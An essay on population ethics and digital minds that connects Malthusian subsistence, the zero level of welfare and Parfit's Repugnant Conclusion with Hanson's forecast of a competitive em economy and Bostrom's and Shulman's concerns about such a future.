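# Subsistence, lives worth living and population ethics in a competitive future

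## Subsistence, the zero level and the Repugnant Conclusion

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. One of its central problems is whether a huge population of badly off people could be better than a smaller population of well-off ones. Economists have also studied large, poor populations. In 1798 Thomas Malthus argued that human populations tend to grow until most people are poor. Both subjects bear on digital minds, which are minds that run on computers, whether engineers built them as artificial intelligence or copied them from brains. Suppose a digital mind works for pay that exactly covers its electricity, its share of a machine and the eventual replacement of that machine. Someone then makes a trillion copies of it, and each copy earns and spends the same amount.

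Is life good for any one of those copies? Would a world with all trillion of them be better than a world with a billion minds that have money to spare? The answers draw on three claims. The economic claim is that competition among minds so easy to copy would push earnings down to running costs. The welfare claim is about how life at that income goes for the mind that lives it, and the ethical claim is about how much such lives add to the value of an outcome. These claims are easy to confuse because "subsistence" suggests misery as well as a level of income.

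### How incomes return to subsistence

The economic historian Gregory Clark sets out the modern form of Malthus's model in *The Logic of the Malthusian Economy*, a draft chapter of his book *A Farewell to Alms* (2007). The model's three assumptions are that the birth rate rises with income, that the death rate falls with income, and that income per person falls as the population grows, because the supply of land is fixed and each extra worker adds less to the harvest than the one before.

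When people are few and land is plentiful, incomes are high, so births exceed deaths and the population grows. Growth lowers the average income, which reduces births and raises deaths, until the population stops growing at the one income where births equal deaths. If the population starts out too large, deaths exceed births, and the population shrinks until incomes recover to the same level. Economists call this income the subsistence level, and a population that has settled there is in Malthusian equilibrium.

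As an invented example, let *y* be income per person, and suppose that each year there are 20 + *y* births and 40 − *y* deaths per thousand people. The two are equal at *y* = 10, with 30 births and 30 deaths per thousand. (In a stable population, life expectancy at birth is the inverse of the death rate, so people live about 33 years on average.) If the land yields 10,000 units a year, it supports 1,000 people. Now an invention doubles the harvest. Income rises to 20, births rise to 40 and deaths fall to 20, so the population at first grows by 2% a year. It keeps growing, but ever more slowly, until 2,000 people live on an income of 10 each, the same as before the invention.

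Disease, more strangely, makes the survivors richer. Suppose a new illness adds 4 deaths per thousand at every income. Births and deaths now balance at *y* = 12, so the people who remain permanently earn a fifth more, though they live only about 31 years. Clark points out that, by the same logic, hygiene and peace made preindustrial people poorer. The economist Bryan Caplan objected to part of this in *Reply to Clark* (2007). He argued that a disaster that kills people only by cutting their incomes changes how much a given population can produce, but not the death rate at each income. In the invented economy, a blight that halves the original harvest halves the population, and the 500 people left still earn 10.

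So technology and harvests determine how many people there are, while the birth and death schedules alone determine their income. Those schedules depend partly on custom, such as when people marry, and the resulting income need not be near starvation. In Clark's figures for England, the population was stable around 1400 and again around 1650, so by definition incomes were at subsistence both times. Yet an unskilled farm labourer's daily wage would buy about eighteen pounds of wheat in 1400 and about nine in 1650, though two pounds a day would have kept him fit for work. According to *The Malthusian Trap*, Malthus came to accept in his second edition that subsistence income differs between countries. How well the model fits history is a separate dispute. The historian Bret Devereaux, in ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025), accepts that the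 conclusion follows from the premises but denies that the premises generally held.

For digital minds, copying takes the place of birth, and shutdown or hardware failure takes the place of death. As long as a new copy can earn more than it costs to run, someone has a reason to make one. Each new copy competes for work and lowers the wage. Copying stops being profitable when the wage just covers the cost of running and replacing a copy, and that wage is the subsistence level for a digital mind.

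### Four thresholds

The subsistence level is the income at which a population neither grows nor shrinks. People who discuss poor populations often confuse it with three other thresholds.

One of these is the point at which somebody wants to go on living, which is a wish about the future. In *Better than nothing*, a paper on what makes a life good or bad overall, Brown (2023) counts a future as worth living if the life with that future added is better than the same life would be if it ended now. The part already lived serves as the baseline, but a whole life has no such baseline because nothing comes before it. A woman with forty wretched years behind her and two pleasant ones ahead has good reason to go on, though her life as a whole may still have been bad for her. A man in the last painful month of a very good life may reasonably want it to end. Trifan, in a thesis that follows the philosopher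 David Benatar, similarly argues that a condition can be bad enough to make a life not worth starting without being bad enough to make it worth ending.

The wish to live may also be a poor measure of how good a life is. Ryberg (2004) argues that people overrate ordinary lives because they are disposed to self-preservation, their memory is selective and their preferences adapt to their circumstances. He thinks these lives are often close to neutral. This psychological claim is contestable, but even if it is wrong, wanting to go on living is different from having a good life, and evidence for one is at best indirect evidence for the other.

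The zero level is the lifetime welfare at which a life is neither good nor bad for the one who lives it. A life worth living has welfare above this level. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2005), in *Population Ethics and the Value of Life*, define a neutral life as one that is as good for the person as a life without any experiences, and assign it the number zero. They count welfare over whole lifetimes because principles that count it period by period can have absurd implications about ending lives early. The neutral income connects the zero level with economics. It is the income at which a life of a given kind has zero welfare.

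Finally, the critical level concerns the value of the outcome. It is the lifetime welfare at which adding one person to a population, while leaving everyone else exactly as well off, makes the outcome neither better nor worse. Blackorby and colleagues argue that this level need not be zero. On their view, people who never exist have no interests, so nobody gains by coming into existence, and a life can be mildly good for the person living it without its addition making the world better.

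These definitions do not determine the order of the thresholds. The birth and death schedules fix the subsistence level, and neither includes welfare. Suppose that the neutral income for an English labourer's life was equivalent to five pounds of wheat a day. Then the populations of 1400 and 1650 were both at subsistence and both above the zero level. If the neutral income was twelve pounds, the labourers of 1400 had lives worth living and those of 1650 did not. Malthus's model is equally consistent with either case. Most writers do place the critical level at or above zero, because a negative critical level would count the addition of some bad lives as an improvement. That is a sound ethical judgement, but the definition does not require it.

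Income is also an imperfect guide to welfare. In the invented economy, disease raised incomes and shortened lives, and it is not clear that anyone was better off. Devereaux compares two societies where people eat the same 3,000 calories a day, but one has tiled roofs, plenty of pottery and clean water from an aqueduct, while the other has mud huts and a well. A basic Malthusian analysis treats them as the same. The gap between income and welfare could be wider still for digital minds, because two minds might have identical hardware bills while one enjoys its work and the other dreads it.

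### Totals, averages and the Repugnant Conclusion

A population axiology is a theory that ranks outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. The two simplest fit in a line each. With *N* for the number of people who ever live and *Q* for their average lifetime welfare, the value *V* of an outcome is

- total view: *V* = *N* × *Q*
- average view: *V* = *Q*

*Population Ethics* (Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill, 2023) compares 100 people at welfare level 10 with 200 people at level 5. Both populations have a total of 1,000, so the total view ranks them as equally good, while the average view prefers the smaller one. The total view's ranking depends on where zero lies. If a neutral life is really at 2 on this scale, the corrected totals are 100 × 8 = 800 and 200 × 3 = 600, and the total view also prefers the smaller population. Moving the zero point can change the ranking only when the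 populations differ in size, because otherwise both totals change by the same amount.

On the total view, we can calculate the value of the trillion copies once we know their welfare level. If each copy's life is worth 0.01, together they contribute ten billion units, as much as a billion minds at level 10. On the average view, the copies improve the world only if their average welfare is higher than that of everyone else who ever lives, and the welfare of minds at subsistence may well be lower.

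Few philosophers defend the average view, because it has implausible implications. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion*, the view implies that if a world's only inhabitant suffers constant torture, adding millions of people who suffer very slightly less would make that world better, because the average would rise. It can also imply that it is better to add a few miserable lives to a happy population than to add many good lives slightly below the existing average.

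The total view has a notorious implication of its own, which the philosopher Derek Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion. *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life* (Parfit 2004) compares ten billion people, all with a very high quality of life, with a much larger population whose lives are barely worth living. If the second population is large enough, its existence would be better, other things being equal. Parfit calls the first population A and the second Z. If *n* people each have welfare *a*, then more than *n* × *a* / *e* people with welfare *e* have a larger total, however small *e* is, provided it is above zero. For example, if each of the ten billion people in A has welfare 100 and each person in Z has welfare 0.1, Z has the larger total when it contains more than ten trillion people.

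Parfit found the Repugnant Conclusion hard to accept and thought most people do too. Rejecting the total view is not enough to avoid it. In *The Repugnant Conclusion*, Arrhenius and Andersson (2022) stress that it is a problem for any moral theory on which welfare matters, at least when other things are equal. Several arguments reach the same conclusion without assuming that total welfare is what matters. Some philosophers accept the conclusion.

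The Repugnant Conclusion is not a forecast, and it does not imply that a society with limited resources should grow until life is barely worth living. Parfit points out in a note that each person uses up resources just to reach the level at which life starts to be worth living, and those resources produce no surplus of happiness. In the invented economy with its original harvest of 10,000 units, suppose that the neutral income and the subsistence level are both 10, and that each person's welfare equals the natural logarithm of *y*/10. In Malthusian equilibrium, 1,000 people live at exactly the zero level and total welfare is zero. Total welfare is highest with about 368 people, each with an income of about 27. A defender of the total view would therefore want the population to stop growing well before the Malthusian process stops it. On this view, whether a world at subsistence is good depends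 on whether the subsistence level is above the neutral income, and competition does not by itself ensure that it is.

### What a life barely worth living is like

Parfit describes two ways a life might be barely worth living. Its ecstasies might make its agonies seem just worth enduring, or it might be painless but drab, with nothing bad in it and very little good. He asks readers to imagine that people in Z have drab lives, with only "muzak and potatoes". Chappell and colleagues note that some critics doubt whether such a life is worth living at all. If it isn't, the example makes Z look worse than it should.

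A drab life and a turbulent one can have the same net welfare on one way of counting and very different net welfare on another. Suppose the drab life contains 1 unit of pleasure and no pain, and the turbulent life contains 101 units of pleasure and 100 of pain. If we simply subtract pain from pleasure, both are worth 1. But some hedonists hold that pain is worse than pleasure is good. If each unit of pain counts double, the drab life is still worth 1 and the turbulent life is worth −99.

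Brown uses a similar asymmetry to show that even defining zero is difficult. If pain counts double, a life with 12 units of pleasure and 8 of pain is worth −4, and a life with 1 unit of pleasure and 2 of pain is worth −3. Defining a good life as one with more pleasure than pain would make the first life good and the second bad, although the first is worse. Comparing each life with an empty one, such as a lifelong coma, avoids the contradiction because both are worse than the empty life, but this requires accepting that the empty life is neutral. *The Neutrality of Life* considers a related question, whether being alive adds value beyond whatever the life contains, and argues that it does not. If it did, a life with slightly more bad in it than good could still be worth living, and the neutral income would be lower.

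Rival theories of welfare underlie these puzzles. Hedonists count only pleasure and pain, so they place zero where the two balance, at whatever exchange rate is correct. Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. On their view, zero may lie where satisfied and frustrated desires offset each other, though Brown points out that some preferences cannot be split into separate items and added up, because how much a person wants of one thing can depend on how much there is of another. Objective-list theorists think that certain things, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them, and place zero where the goods and bads on the list cancel out.

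Brown tries to define the zero level without choosing among these theories, using the idea that a good life is better for being longer and a bad life is better for being shorter. He proves that no definition based on how a life's value changes with its length can work for every possible assignment of values to lives. Such a definition fails, for example, if welfare is average pleasure per unit of time. Steady bliss is then no better for lasting longer, so it counts as neutral, as does steady mild contentment, although the bliss is plainly better. Brown advises being wary of doing population ethics as though the theory of welfare made no difference.

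The choice of a theory of well-being makes a large difference to how we value the lives of the trillion copies. Suppose that each copy mildly enjoys its work, wants nothing else, and has no friends and no knowledge beyond the job. A hedonist would put such a life a little above zero. A desire theorist would probably agree, perhaps with misgivings if a designer chose those desires for the employer's convenience. An objective-list theorist would say that the life lacks most of what makes a life good, and could put it slightly below zero. If the hedonist is right and each life is worth 0.01, the total view counts the copies as a gain of ten billion units, but if each is worth −0.01, it counts them as a loss of the same size.

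## The view that poor digital lives would be worth living

The economist Robin Hanson has argued since the 1990s that lives like those of the trillion copies would be worth living. He expects competition to produce an economy of digital minds that earn little more than their running costs, and he thinks the arrival of such minds would be an improvement. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), Hanson imagined that engineers learn to model small parts of a brain, such as cells and synapses, well before they understand how the whole brain produces thought. They could then copy a particular person's brain into a computer piece by piece, much as a programmer can move software to a new machine without knowing how it works. Hanson called the result an upload, and in later work an em, short for emulation.

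An upload would behave like the person it came from, so it would claim to have feelings. Hanson concedes that some people will doubt this claim. If uploads have no feelings, their lives are neither good nor bad for them, whatever they earn. His argument about welfare applies if uploads feel roughly what the original people would have felt.

### A lawyer decides whether to copy herself

To work out how many uploads there would be, Hanson imagines an upload who works as a contract lawyer and is offered money to cover the cost of copying her. She is indifferent to having more people like herself around. She would keep her job, spouse and possessions, while the copy would start with her training but none of these. Hanson thinks she might agree if she believes the copy would consider its life worth living, by which he means better to have existed than not. The copy could earn a lawyer's wages,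 so she has to judge whether those wages, plus interest on any money it starts with, would pay for some minimum standard of living.

If wages are far enough above that minimum, the copy could start life in debt for its computer, repay the loan from its earnings, and still be glad to exist. Hanson then drops the assumption that the lawyer is indifferent. The lawyer may want the company of copies, and she may dislike competing with them for work. After weighing all this, she would make a copy only if the expected income were high enough.

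Suppose, to invent some numbers, that wages start at 100 a day. Most lawyers will make a copy only if it can expect to earn at least 40, some will accept 20, and a handful will accept 14. At first everyone makes copies. Each copy takes on work, so the wage falls, and at 40 most lawyers stop. The others continue until it reaches 20, and the handful until it reaches 14. Hanson points out that a few willing lawyers are enough to push wages this low, provided there are too many of them to agree to keep wages high. By the end there are more contract lawyers than ever, but many of the original ones have lost their work, and a large share of the profession could be copies of a single person.

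Human parents could not do this nearly as fast, because children take decades to raise and train. A copy is ready to work immediately, so the population can grow as quickly as factories can build hardware and somebody can pay for it. Whether wages would fall this far depends on economic assumptions that other economists dispute.

Hanson doesn't think the fall in income is bad from the point of view of those who make the copies, because they could have stayed few and rich. By copying, they show that they prefer many poorer copies to one richer one, just as parents show that they prefer having children to the money and leisure they give up.

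On this account, the copier's judgement keeps welfare above a minimum, because she knows the copy extremely well and makes it only if she expects its life to be worth living. One commenter on Overcoming Bias, Hanson's blog, argued that this is a stronger kind of consent than any parents can give for a child, because the copier has the same mind as the copy until a moment before the copying. Another replied that the original could be relaxing on a luxurious island while her copy does drudgery that she would never accept for herself. In other words, knowing what the copy would want doesn't guarantee that the original will act on it. Hanson's lawyer does act on it, but only because Hanson stipulates that she asks how the copy would see its own life.

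Even an honest copier can misjudge future wages. A lawyer who insists on a wage of at least 40 might make a copy when the wage is 60, only for that copy to be competing for work at 14 a month later. Her minimum protects the copy only if she foresaw what her colleagues would do.

### What stops the copying

Hanson describes two ways the population explosion could end. One, which he calls a values limit, occurs if almost no capable, versatile upload thinks copies are worth making at the going wage. In the invented example this happens at 14, when even the handful refuse to go on. A values limit works like late marriage in Malthus's model, which stops population growth while incomes are still above starvation level.

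The subsistence level depends on how spending affects productivity. Suppose an uploaded lawyer spends 10 a day on hardware and electricity and 2 on rest and recreation, and earns 12. If she cuts the 2 to 1, she gets tired and makes mistakes, and earns only 10, which doesn't cover the 11 she now spends. Even someone willing to live on less than 12 couldn't do so, because the cut would reduce their earnings by more than it saved. The subsistence level here therefore includes some rest. Hanson accordingly expects uploads to give up "frills", meaning consumption that doesn't pay for itself in long-run productivity, but not to become as poor as possible.

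Hanson thinks that with today's values the explosion would stop at a values limit, because few people who would make productive uploads would be willing to work at subsistence. But he doesn't expect values to stay the same. As wages fall, the uploads who keep copying themselves are those who will accept the lowest wages, and their copies share their attitudes almost exactly. If one capable lawyer in ten thousand is willing to make copies at a wage of 12, her copies can fill the profession, and the wage falls from 14 to 12. Investors would speed this up by looking for such people, who are the most likely to repay their loans. Hanson also mentions that somebody could try to change uploads' values with the equivalent of drugs, or even torture, rerunning the experiment from the same starting point until it worked. He doesn't advocate this, and suspects that ordinary human values are varied enough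 to make it unnecessary.

Hanson expects attitudes to death to change in the same way. An upload might make a copy for a risky venture that will probably fail, leaving the copy unable to pay for its hardware. Many people would regard shutting the copy down as a death, but others might think of it as losing a few hours of memory, like being too drunk to remember a party. Hanson expects the second attitude to spread because those who hold it will take more of the profitable gambles. In the abstract of his essay, he predicts that "most uploads would value life even when life is hard or short".

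This prediction weakens the floor. Two lawyers might both be willing to make copies at 12 for different reasons. One loves contract law, needs little else, and would have a pleasant life on that income. The other expects her copies to be wretched but believes that any existence is better than none. The neutral income is below 12 for copies of the first lawyer and above 12 for copies of the second. Yet both make the same number of copies, and an investor who cares only about repayment has no reason to prefer either. At the start, willingness to make copies at a given wage is decent evidence that life at that wage is good. After strong selection for willingness, it is much weaker evidence, because the population now consists of whoever had the lowest threshold, for whatever reason. Hanson's copying argument can therefore explain why the first copies would have good lives, but not why the last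 ones would.

### Poverty without hunger

Hanson also has reasons for thinking that poor ems would live well that don't depend on the copier's judgement. He sets out many of them in *The Age of Em* (2016), a detailed forecast of an em economy. In the opening pages, in a passage quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), he says he expects the analysis to be useful for at least 30% of future situations if his main assumptions hold, and for at least 10% without that condition.

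Hanson begins by arguing that poverty is normal. In a passage that Bryan Caplan quotes in a review for Econlib (2016), he points out that almost all animals that ever lived, almost all humans until a few hundred years ago, and a billion humans today have lived near subsistence. Caplan replied that a middle-class parent would feel worse on hearing that her child was going to share the fate of almost every animal in history. Caplan is right that the passage gives no comfort by itself, because a very common condition can also be very bad. To reassure readers, Hanson must also claim that most of those poor lives were worth living.

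He makes that claim in *Lift Up Your Eyes*, a post on Overcoming Bias that answers people who kept asking why he wasn't horrified by trillions of ems near subsistence. His short answer is that "poor folks do smile". He says that poor lives usually contain plenty of joy and satisfaction, even if less than rich ones, and that most lives in poor societies are well worth living. For readers who find this too abstract, he recommends *Lift Up*, a documentary he had not yet seen, in which Haitians play, tell stories and remember their dead with affection. He also cites a survey that ranked Nigeria, Mexico, Venezuela, El Salvador and Puerto Rico as the five happiest places in the world, and adds that even in poor countries far more people call themselves happy than unhappy.

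The film is weak evidence, since its makers set out to show joy in a country that the news associates with misery, and people who smile in a good moment may not have good lives. The survey is better evidence, though it is hard to tell whether "quite happy" means "above the zero level". Most of the places on the list are also far from the poorest in the world, and Nigeria's population has been growing fast, so its people are living above subsistence in the Malthusian sense. Still, Hanson is right that anyone who thinks subsistence is obviously incompatible with a good life must also think that most people who have ever lived did not have good lives, which many of his critics overlook.

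Hanson also says that ems would be spared much of what made poverty unpleasant for those people. A poor farmer goes hungry because food is a large part of what it costs to keep him alive. An em's necessities, Hanson explained in a comment under Caplan's review, are things like computers, energy, cooling and communication, so an em that can only just pay for them need not go hungry. In the book he says that poor ems would work much of the time but need not suffer hunger, exhaustion, pain, sickness or grime. Automation would leave them with jobs that are at least modestly challenging, and because nearly all ems would be poor, poverty would not carry the stigma it does in a rich society. He adds that they could have excellent entertainment when they are not working, and a comfortable retirement when they can no longer compete.

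Some of these benefits are more secure than others. The absence of hunger follows from what an em is. Entertainment and retirement cost money, and Hanson predicts in his essay that competition will eliminate spending that doesn't pay for itself. In the comments on *Superintelligence 18*, part of an online reading group on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Hanson said that poor ems' surroundings would look very luxurious to us. A reader objected that ems who cared about luxury would lose out to ems who thought only about their jobs. Hanson answered that the surroundings could be luxurious as long as they weren't too distracting. That seems right for a beautiful view from a virtual window, which costs very little to display. But his answer doesn't apply to free time, because an idle em uses hardware that could be used to earn money.

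### Workaholics and threats

Since poor ems would mostly be working, a lot depends on what the work is like for them. Hanson discusses this in *Jiro Lives Worth Living*, another post on Overcoming Bias, using the documentary *Jiro Dreams of Sushi*, about an 85-year-old chef who prefers to work all day, every day, repeating the same actions and looking for tiny improvements. Hanson had not seen anyone call this a wasted life, and many people thought it exemplary. He then changes the example one step at a time. First, Jiro is not rich but has enough to eat and stays warm and healthy. Next, he brings the same skill and fascination to making plywood. Then other workers improve until he is only average, though the work still absorbs him just as much. If his life is still worth living, Hanson asks, what about a world with trillions of em copies of the few hundred most dedicated workaholics, most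 of them working near subsistence?

The steps make a good case that neither money nor rank is essential to a life like Jiro's. His love of the work keeps the life good throughout, and the example assumes that employers would choose people who have that love. Caplan's review gives this assumption some support, since he thinks ems would mostly be copies of "humble workaholics" who serve their employers without complaint. But commenters on Overcoming Bias pointed out that some workaholics work constantly to keep painful memories away, and one suggested that an employer might prefer somebody who enjoys the work less but copes better with being nothing special among billions of identical colleagues. In the same discussion, a commenter who appears to be Hanson set a fairly low bar, asking only whether workaholics' lives are within an order of magnitude of being worth as much as typical ones. If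 a typical human life is worth 10, a life worth 1 would pass.

Caplan also asked why employers would not threaten their ems with the hunger and pain that ems are otherwise spared, and carry out enough of the threats to make the rest believable. Hanson had written in the book that employers in advanced industries hardly ever use pain today, which suggests that it does little to motivate such workers. Caplan replied that employers today avoid it because free workers would quit. Where workers could not quit, as in Stalin's Soviet Union, the authorities used fear freely, even on nuclear scientists. According to a later post on Econlib, Hanson counted this among the objections he took most seriously.

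Part of his answer, as he told Gizmodo, is that slavery offers little profit when wages are near subsistence, and that higher wages attracted slavers. An owner gains the difference between what a slave produces and what the slave costs to keep, which is almost nothing at subsistence. This removes one motive for owning ems, but not the one Caplan has in mind. If a frightened em produced 13 where a contented one produced 12, and both cost 12 to run, fear would be profitable until every employer used it. So the answer depends on whether fear makes people better at demanding mental work. One commenter on Overcoming Bias was sure that a ruthless company would hire ems who were terrified of deletion, because they would work as hard as they could. Another thought that creative work needs people who want to do it. Hanson's point about modern employers favours the second view, but Caplan's example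 shows that it doesn't always hold.

### Looking before disowning

Many people feel revulsion at the em world before they consider any of these arguments. Hanson compares them to parents thinking of disowning a child. He says such parents ought first to study the child's life and opinions in some detail, and to ask themselves whether the values at stake are really central to them or are opinions they picked up along the way. Foragers criticised farmers, and farmers criticised industrial society, and we would now advise both to look more closely before rejecting their successors. Hanson wants people to see the em world from the point of view of its typical residents, and to find out what they enjoy, what they are proud of and what they would criticise about us. He doesn't say that everyone who does this will approve, and if some still want to disown their descendants, he "cannot confidently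 say" that they are wrong.

In a later post on Overcoming Bias, he gives another reason to distrust first reactions. He thinks people in rich countries live in an unusual period, when wealth protects them from the consequences of strange beliefs and impractical values. Their ancestors lived closer to subsistence and behaved in ways better adapted to survival, and he thinks their distant descendants will too. He admits that when he first made this comparison, he did not think much about how hard and painful the return to such conditions might be. This is a significant omission in a defence of poor futures, because the transition to an em society could be terrible even if the settled society was pleasant.

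Critics have questioned whether ems are our descendants at all. Caplan says that his descendants will be biological humans. Hanson has since extended the idea of descent to AI systems that aren't copied from a brain. In a 2023 essay quoted in On Memetics' *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), he writes that human-level AIs will literally be our descendants, and that natural selection favours instincts for siding with one's descendants even when they are very different. Even if he is right about the biology, this has no bearing on welfare, because natural selection can favour creating descendants who are miserable.

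The advice to look closely is good, but relying on the residents' own opinions is a problem. Hanson predicts that selection will fill the em world with minds that value life even when it is hard. If so, these minds would probably say they were glad to exist whether or not their lives were good.

### Unhappy uploads that love life

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, put a version of this problem to Hanson, describing uploads that love life but are unhappy. Competition eliminates uploads that don't want to go on living or won't work for subsistence wages, but it need not eliminate unhappy ones that keep working. Many of these uploads also die against their wishes when their earnings don't cover their running costs. If asked whether they wanted to live, they would all enthusiastically say yes.

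Hanson replied that Armstrong must think the lives of typical animals, and of typical humans in history, were not worth living, and must see people like himself as rare exceptions. Armstrong answered that he would have preferred those lives to be better rather than more numerous. As for the deaths, Hanson said that any competitive world contains plenty of death if we define the word broadly enough, but that this need not involve terror, because how a mind feels about its ending depends on its psychology and on how it frames the event. When another participant pressed him on whether he favoured the em future, he compared it with humanity continuing without ems. He said the ems would add trillions of lives worth living to the billions of human lives that would exist anyway, and that this sounded good to him.

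Hanson's reply about history is a fair challenge to somebody who thinks that poverty ruins lives, but it doesn't answer Armstrong's case. One can consistently think that most medieval peasants had good lives and that Armstrong's uploads do not. The peasants loved life and also had ordinary human pleasures, friendships and festivals, whereas the uploads still love life after their happiness has gone. Hanson has to show that this combination is either unlikely or not so bad. His remark about death is stronger, since an em that really regards deletion as like forgetting an evening may have nothing to dread. But Armstrong's uploads want to live, and Hanson doesn't show that such minds would take deletion so lightly.

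How bad the case is depends partly on the theory of welfare. A hedonist would say that an upload with more pain than pleasure has a bad life, however much it loves living. A desire theorist could disagree, because the upload gets what it wants most, at least until its money runs out. Hanson's standard, whether the copy would consider its life worth living, is closer to the desire theorist's. By that standard, many of Armstrong's uploads might have good lives, which some readers will take as a reason to reject the standard.

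The objection is also much stronger for some ems than for others. In comments on workaholics that appear to be his, Hanson stresses that early on people could make only small changes to the design of a human brain, though he is certain that our descendants will eventually diverge from us. An em copied from a volunteer last year would still have a human mixture of wants and feelings, so if it asked for another copy of itself, we would have good reason to believe that it liked being alive. We would have much less reason to believe this of an em that made the same request after its lineage had spent a thousand generations competing to accept the lowest wage.

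## The view that competition removes what makes life good

Over a thousand generations of competition, a lineage of ems may lose its taste for company, music and rest, along with its reluctance to work for low wages. It may even lose its capacity to feel anything. Bostrom (2004) argues in *The Future of Human Evolution* that we have no good reason to rule this out.

He argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, which holds that because evolution has led from simple replicators to minds, language and science, we can trust it to keep improving things. That past success could be luck. Suppose life dies out early on 99.9% of the planets where it appears. Anyone able to consider the question would still live on one of the other planets and look back on an unbroken record of progress. And even if the rise of minds like ours was nearly inevitable, the conditions that favoured them may not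 last.

Bostrom thinks present human tastes are a poor guide to the future because they are out of evolutionary equilibrium, meaning that selection hasn't yet adjusted them to current conditions. For example, a man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate all the sperm he could to sperm banks, but hardly anyone does this. Bostrom expects that if technology and society stayed as they are for long enough, people would come to want descendants directly, or to dislike contraception. Culture could cause this change faster than genes. He mentions the Hutterites, a religious community that opposes birth control, who average nine children per woman. Uploads could change faster still, because a copy doesn't have to grow up.

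This lag shows that people can temporarily keep tastes that selection would eventually remove. But it can't explain why people enjoy dancing and jokes, since, as Bostrom notes, our ancestors already did many such "useless" things in the Pleistocene.

### Outsourcing and drudgery

In Bostrom's "mindless outsourcers" scenario, uploads learn to split a mind into modules, such as one for arithmetic and one for language, and to connect modules from different minds. Modules that follow a common standard work together better and so earn more. An upload then has little reason to maintain her own arithmetic module when she can rent one whenever she does her accounts. Later she also rents a language module, and finally an executive module that reads her goals and manages her life. Uploads who insist on doing their own thinking do it as a hobby, as some people knit their own cardigans.

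Suppose that a complete lawyer costs 12 a day to run, and one who rents an arithmetic module costs 11. Once wages fall to 11, the complete lawyer can't pay her bills. The same thing happens to the remaining lawyers as wages fall to 10 and then 9, until a set of connected modules does the legal work and there is no lawyer, even if nobody wanted this result. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Growing Children For Bostrom’s Disneyland* (2014), Bostrom calls such a society "a Disneyland with no children". He compares it to a world of corporations with no people in them, intricate and productive but with nobody whose welfare matters. He objects to the machines' lack of consciousness, not to their replacing biological humans.

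The scenario could fail at two points. First, Bostrom concedes that bundles of abilities about the size of a human mind might turn out to be the most efficient, because a mathematics module may have to fit closely with a language module, and both with an executive module. Second, people who outsource an ability, such as arithmetic to a calculator, remain conscious. The conscious subject disappears only if competition also replaces whatever remains at the centre and the connected modules don't form a conscious mind of their own. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, treats it as an open question whether any intelligent agent that models itself and the world is conscious. If every such agent is conscious, even ruthless competition would leave much consciousness, because competitors need to be intelligent.

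In Bostrom's other scenario, "all work and no fun", the workers remain conscious. He suggests that much of what gives human life its meaning is the enjoyment of things like humour, love, games, art, friendship and parenting for their own sake. Enjoying these things was adaptive in the past, but in the future the fittest worker may be one who does repetitive, high-intensity work without a break, to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

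### Empty, drab and miserable futures

If the outsourcers win, there are no welfare subjects, or beings for whom things can go well or badly. If the drudges win, there are many, whose lives could be slightly above the zero level, at it, or below it. Bostrom says only that their world would be "radically impoverished". People call all of these futures bad, but they mean different things by "bad".

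Suppose that a well-run future would contain a billion minds at welfare level 10, for a total of ten billion units, and that competition instead fills the world with a trillion workers. If the workers aren't conscious, total welfare is zero, and on the total view this future is as good as one with no minds or machines at all. If each worker's life is worth 0.001, the total is one billion, which is better than nothing but much worse than the well-run future. If each life is worth −0.01, the total is minus ten billion, and it would have been better if the workers had never existed.

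So a miserable future is bad whatever the alternatives, while an empty future is bad only compared with a better one. A drab future where lives are barely worth living is good for the people in it, and someone who calls it bad must either point to a better alternative or deny that adding such lives improves the world.

Bostrom makes a similar distinction in a passage from chapter 11 of *Superintelligence*, which the blog Qualia Computing reprinted as *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (2017). A competitive future could be bad because we failed to create something better, but it could also be "bad in itself", possibly far worse than the original Malthusian condition. He suggests letting emulations choose oblivion if life became permanently worse than annihilation. This option would help some miserable minds, but in an empty future nobody would be there to use it. It also wouldn't help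 Armstrong's unhappy uploads, who love life and would choose to stay.

The boundaries also depend on which theory of welfare one accepts. In the same chapter, Bostrom imagines artificial minds that feel neither pleasure nor pain, because some other system motivates them better. Even if such minds are conscious, a hedonist would put their welfare at zero, but a desire theorist could assign them positive or negative welfare.

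### Workers made to order

A person who had to work constantly and never saw her family again would be wretched. Bostrom warns against concluding that an emulation would be wretched too, because its owner could adjust its mood with the digital equivalent of drugs or neurosurgery. In the economy he describes, investors own the emulations and choose whatever mood gets the most work out of them. The workers' happiness therefore depends on whether it makes them more productive.

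Most people around the world say they are fairly happy, which suggests that a moderately good mood helped our ancestors and might help digital workers. Bostrom finds this argument weak, because what helped hunter-gatherers on the savannah need not help a modified emulation in virtual reality. Cheerfulness may have spread because it advertised good health and standing in the group, in which case people are more cheerful than their work requires. A sullen or anxious determination to avoid mistakes might be best for most jobs. At the pessimistic extreme, he imagines running up a steep treadmill for 49 years without a break and then dying. At the optimistic extreme, joyful eagerness is the most productive state and the emulation economy is close to paradise. Bostrom doesn't claim to know which is right, but he argues that once owners can set moods directly, we can't infer much about how workers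 feel from how pleasant their surroundings are.

Chapter 11 also considers workers who exist only briefly. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, explains why they would be profitable. People work much better at some times than at others, so an employer could save an emulation at its most alert, start a copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy when the task is done. Shulman thinks this might increase productivity severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. Like Hanson, he expects emulations that accept deletion to crowd out those that don't. He thinks some people already hold views that would let them accept it. In a survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere.

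Employers could use the same method for research. Shulman describes putting thousands or millions of copies through different kinds of training or brain alteration, keeping the best and deleting the rest. He expects most alterations to leave the copies impaired or mentally ill. So an economy whose ordinary workers are content might still contain many short lives that are not worth living.

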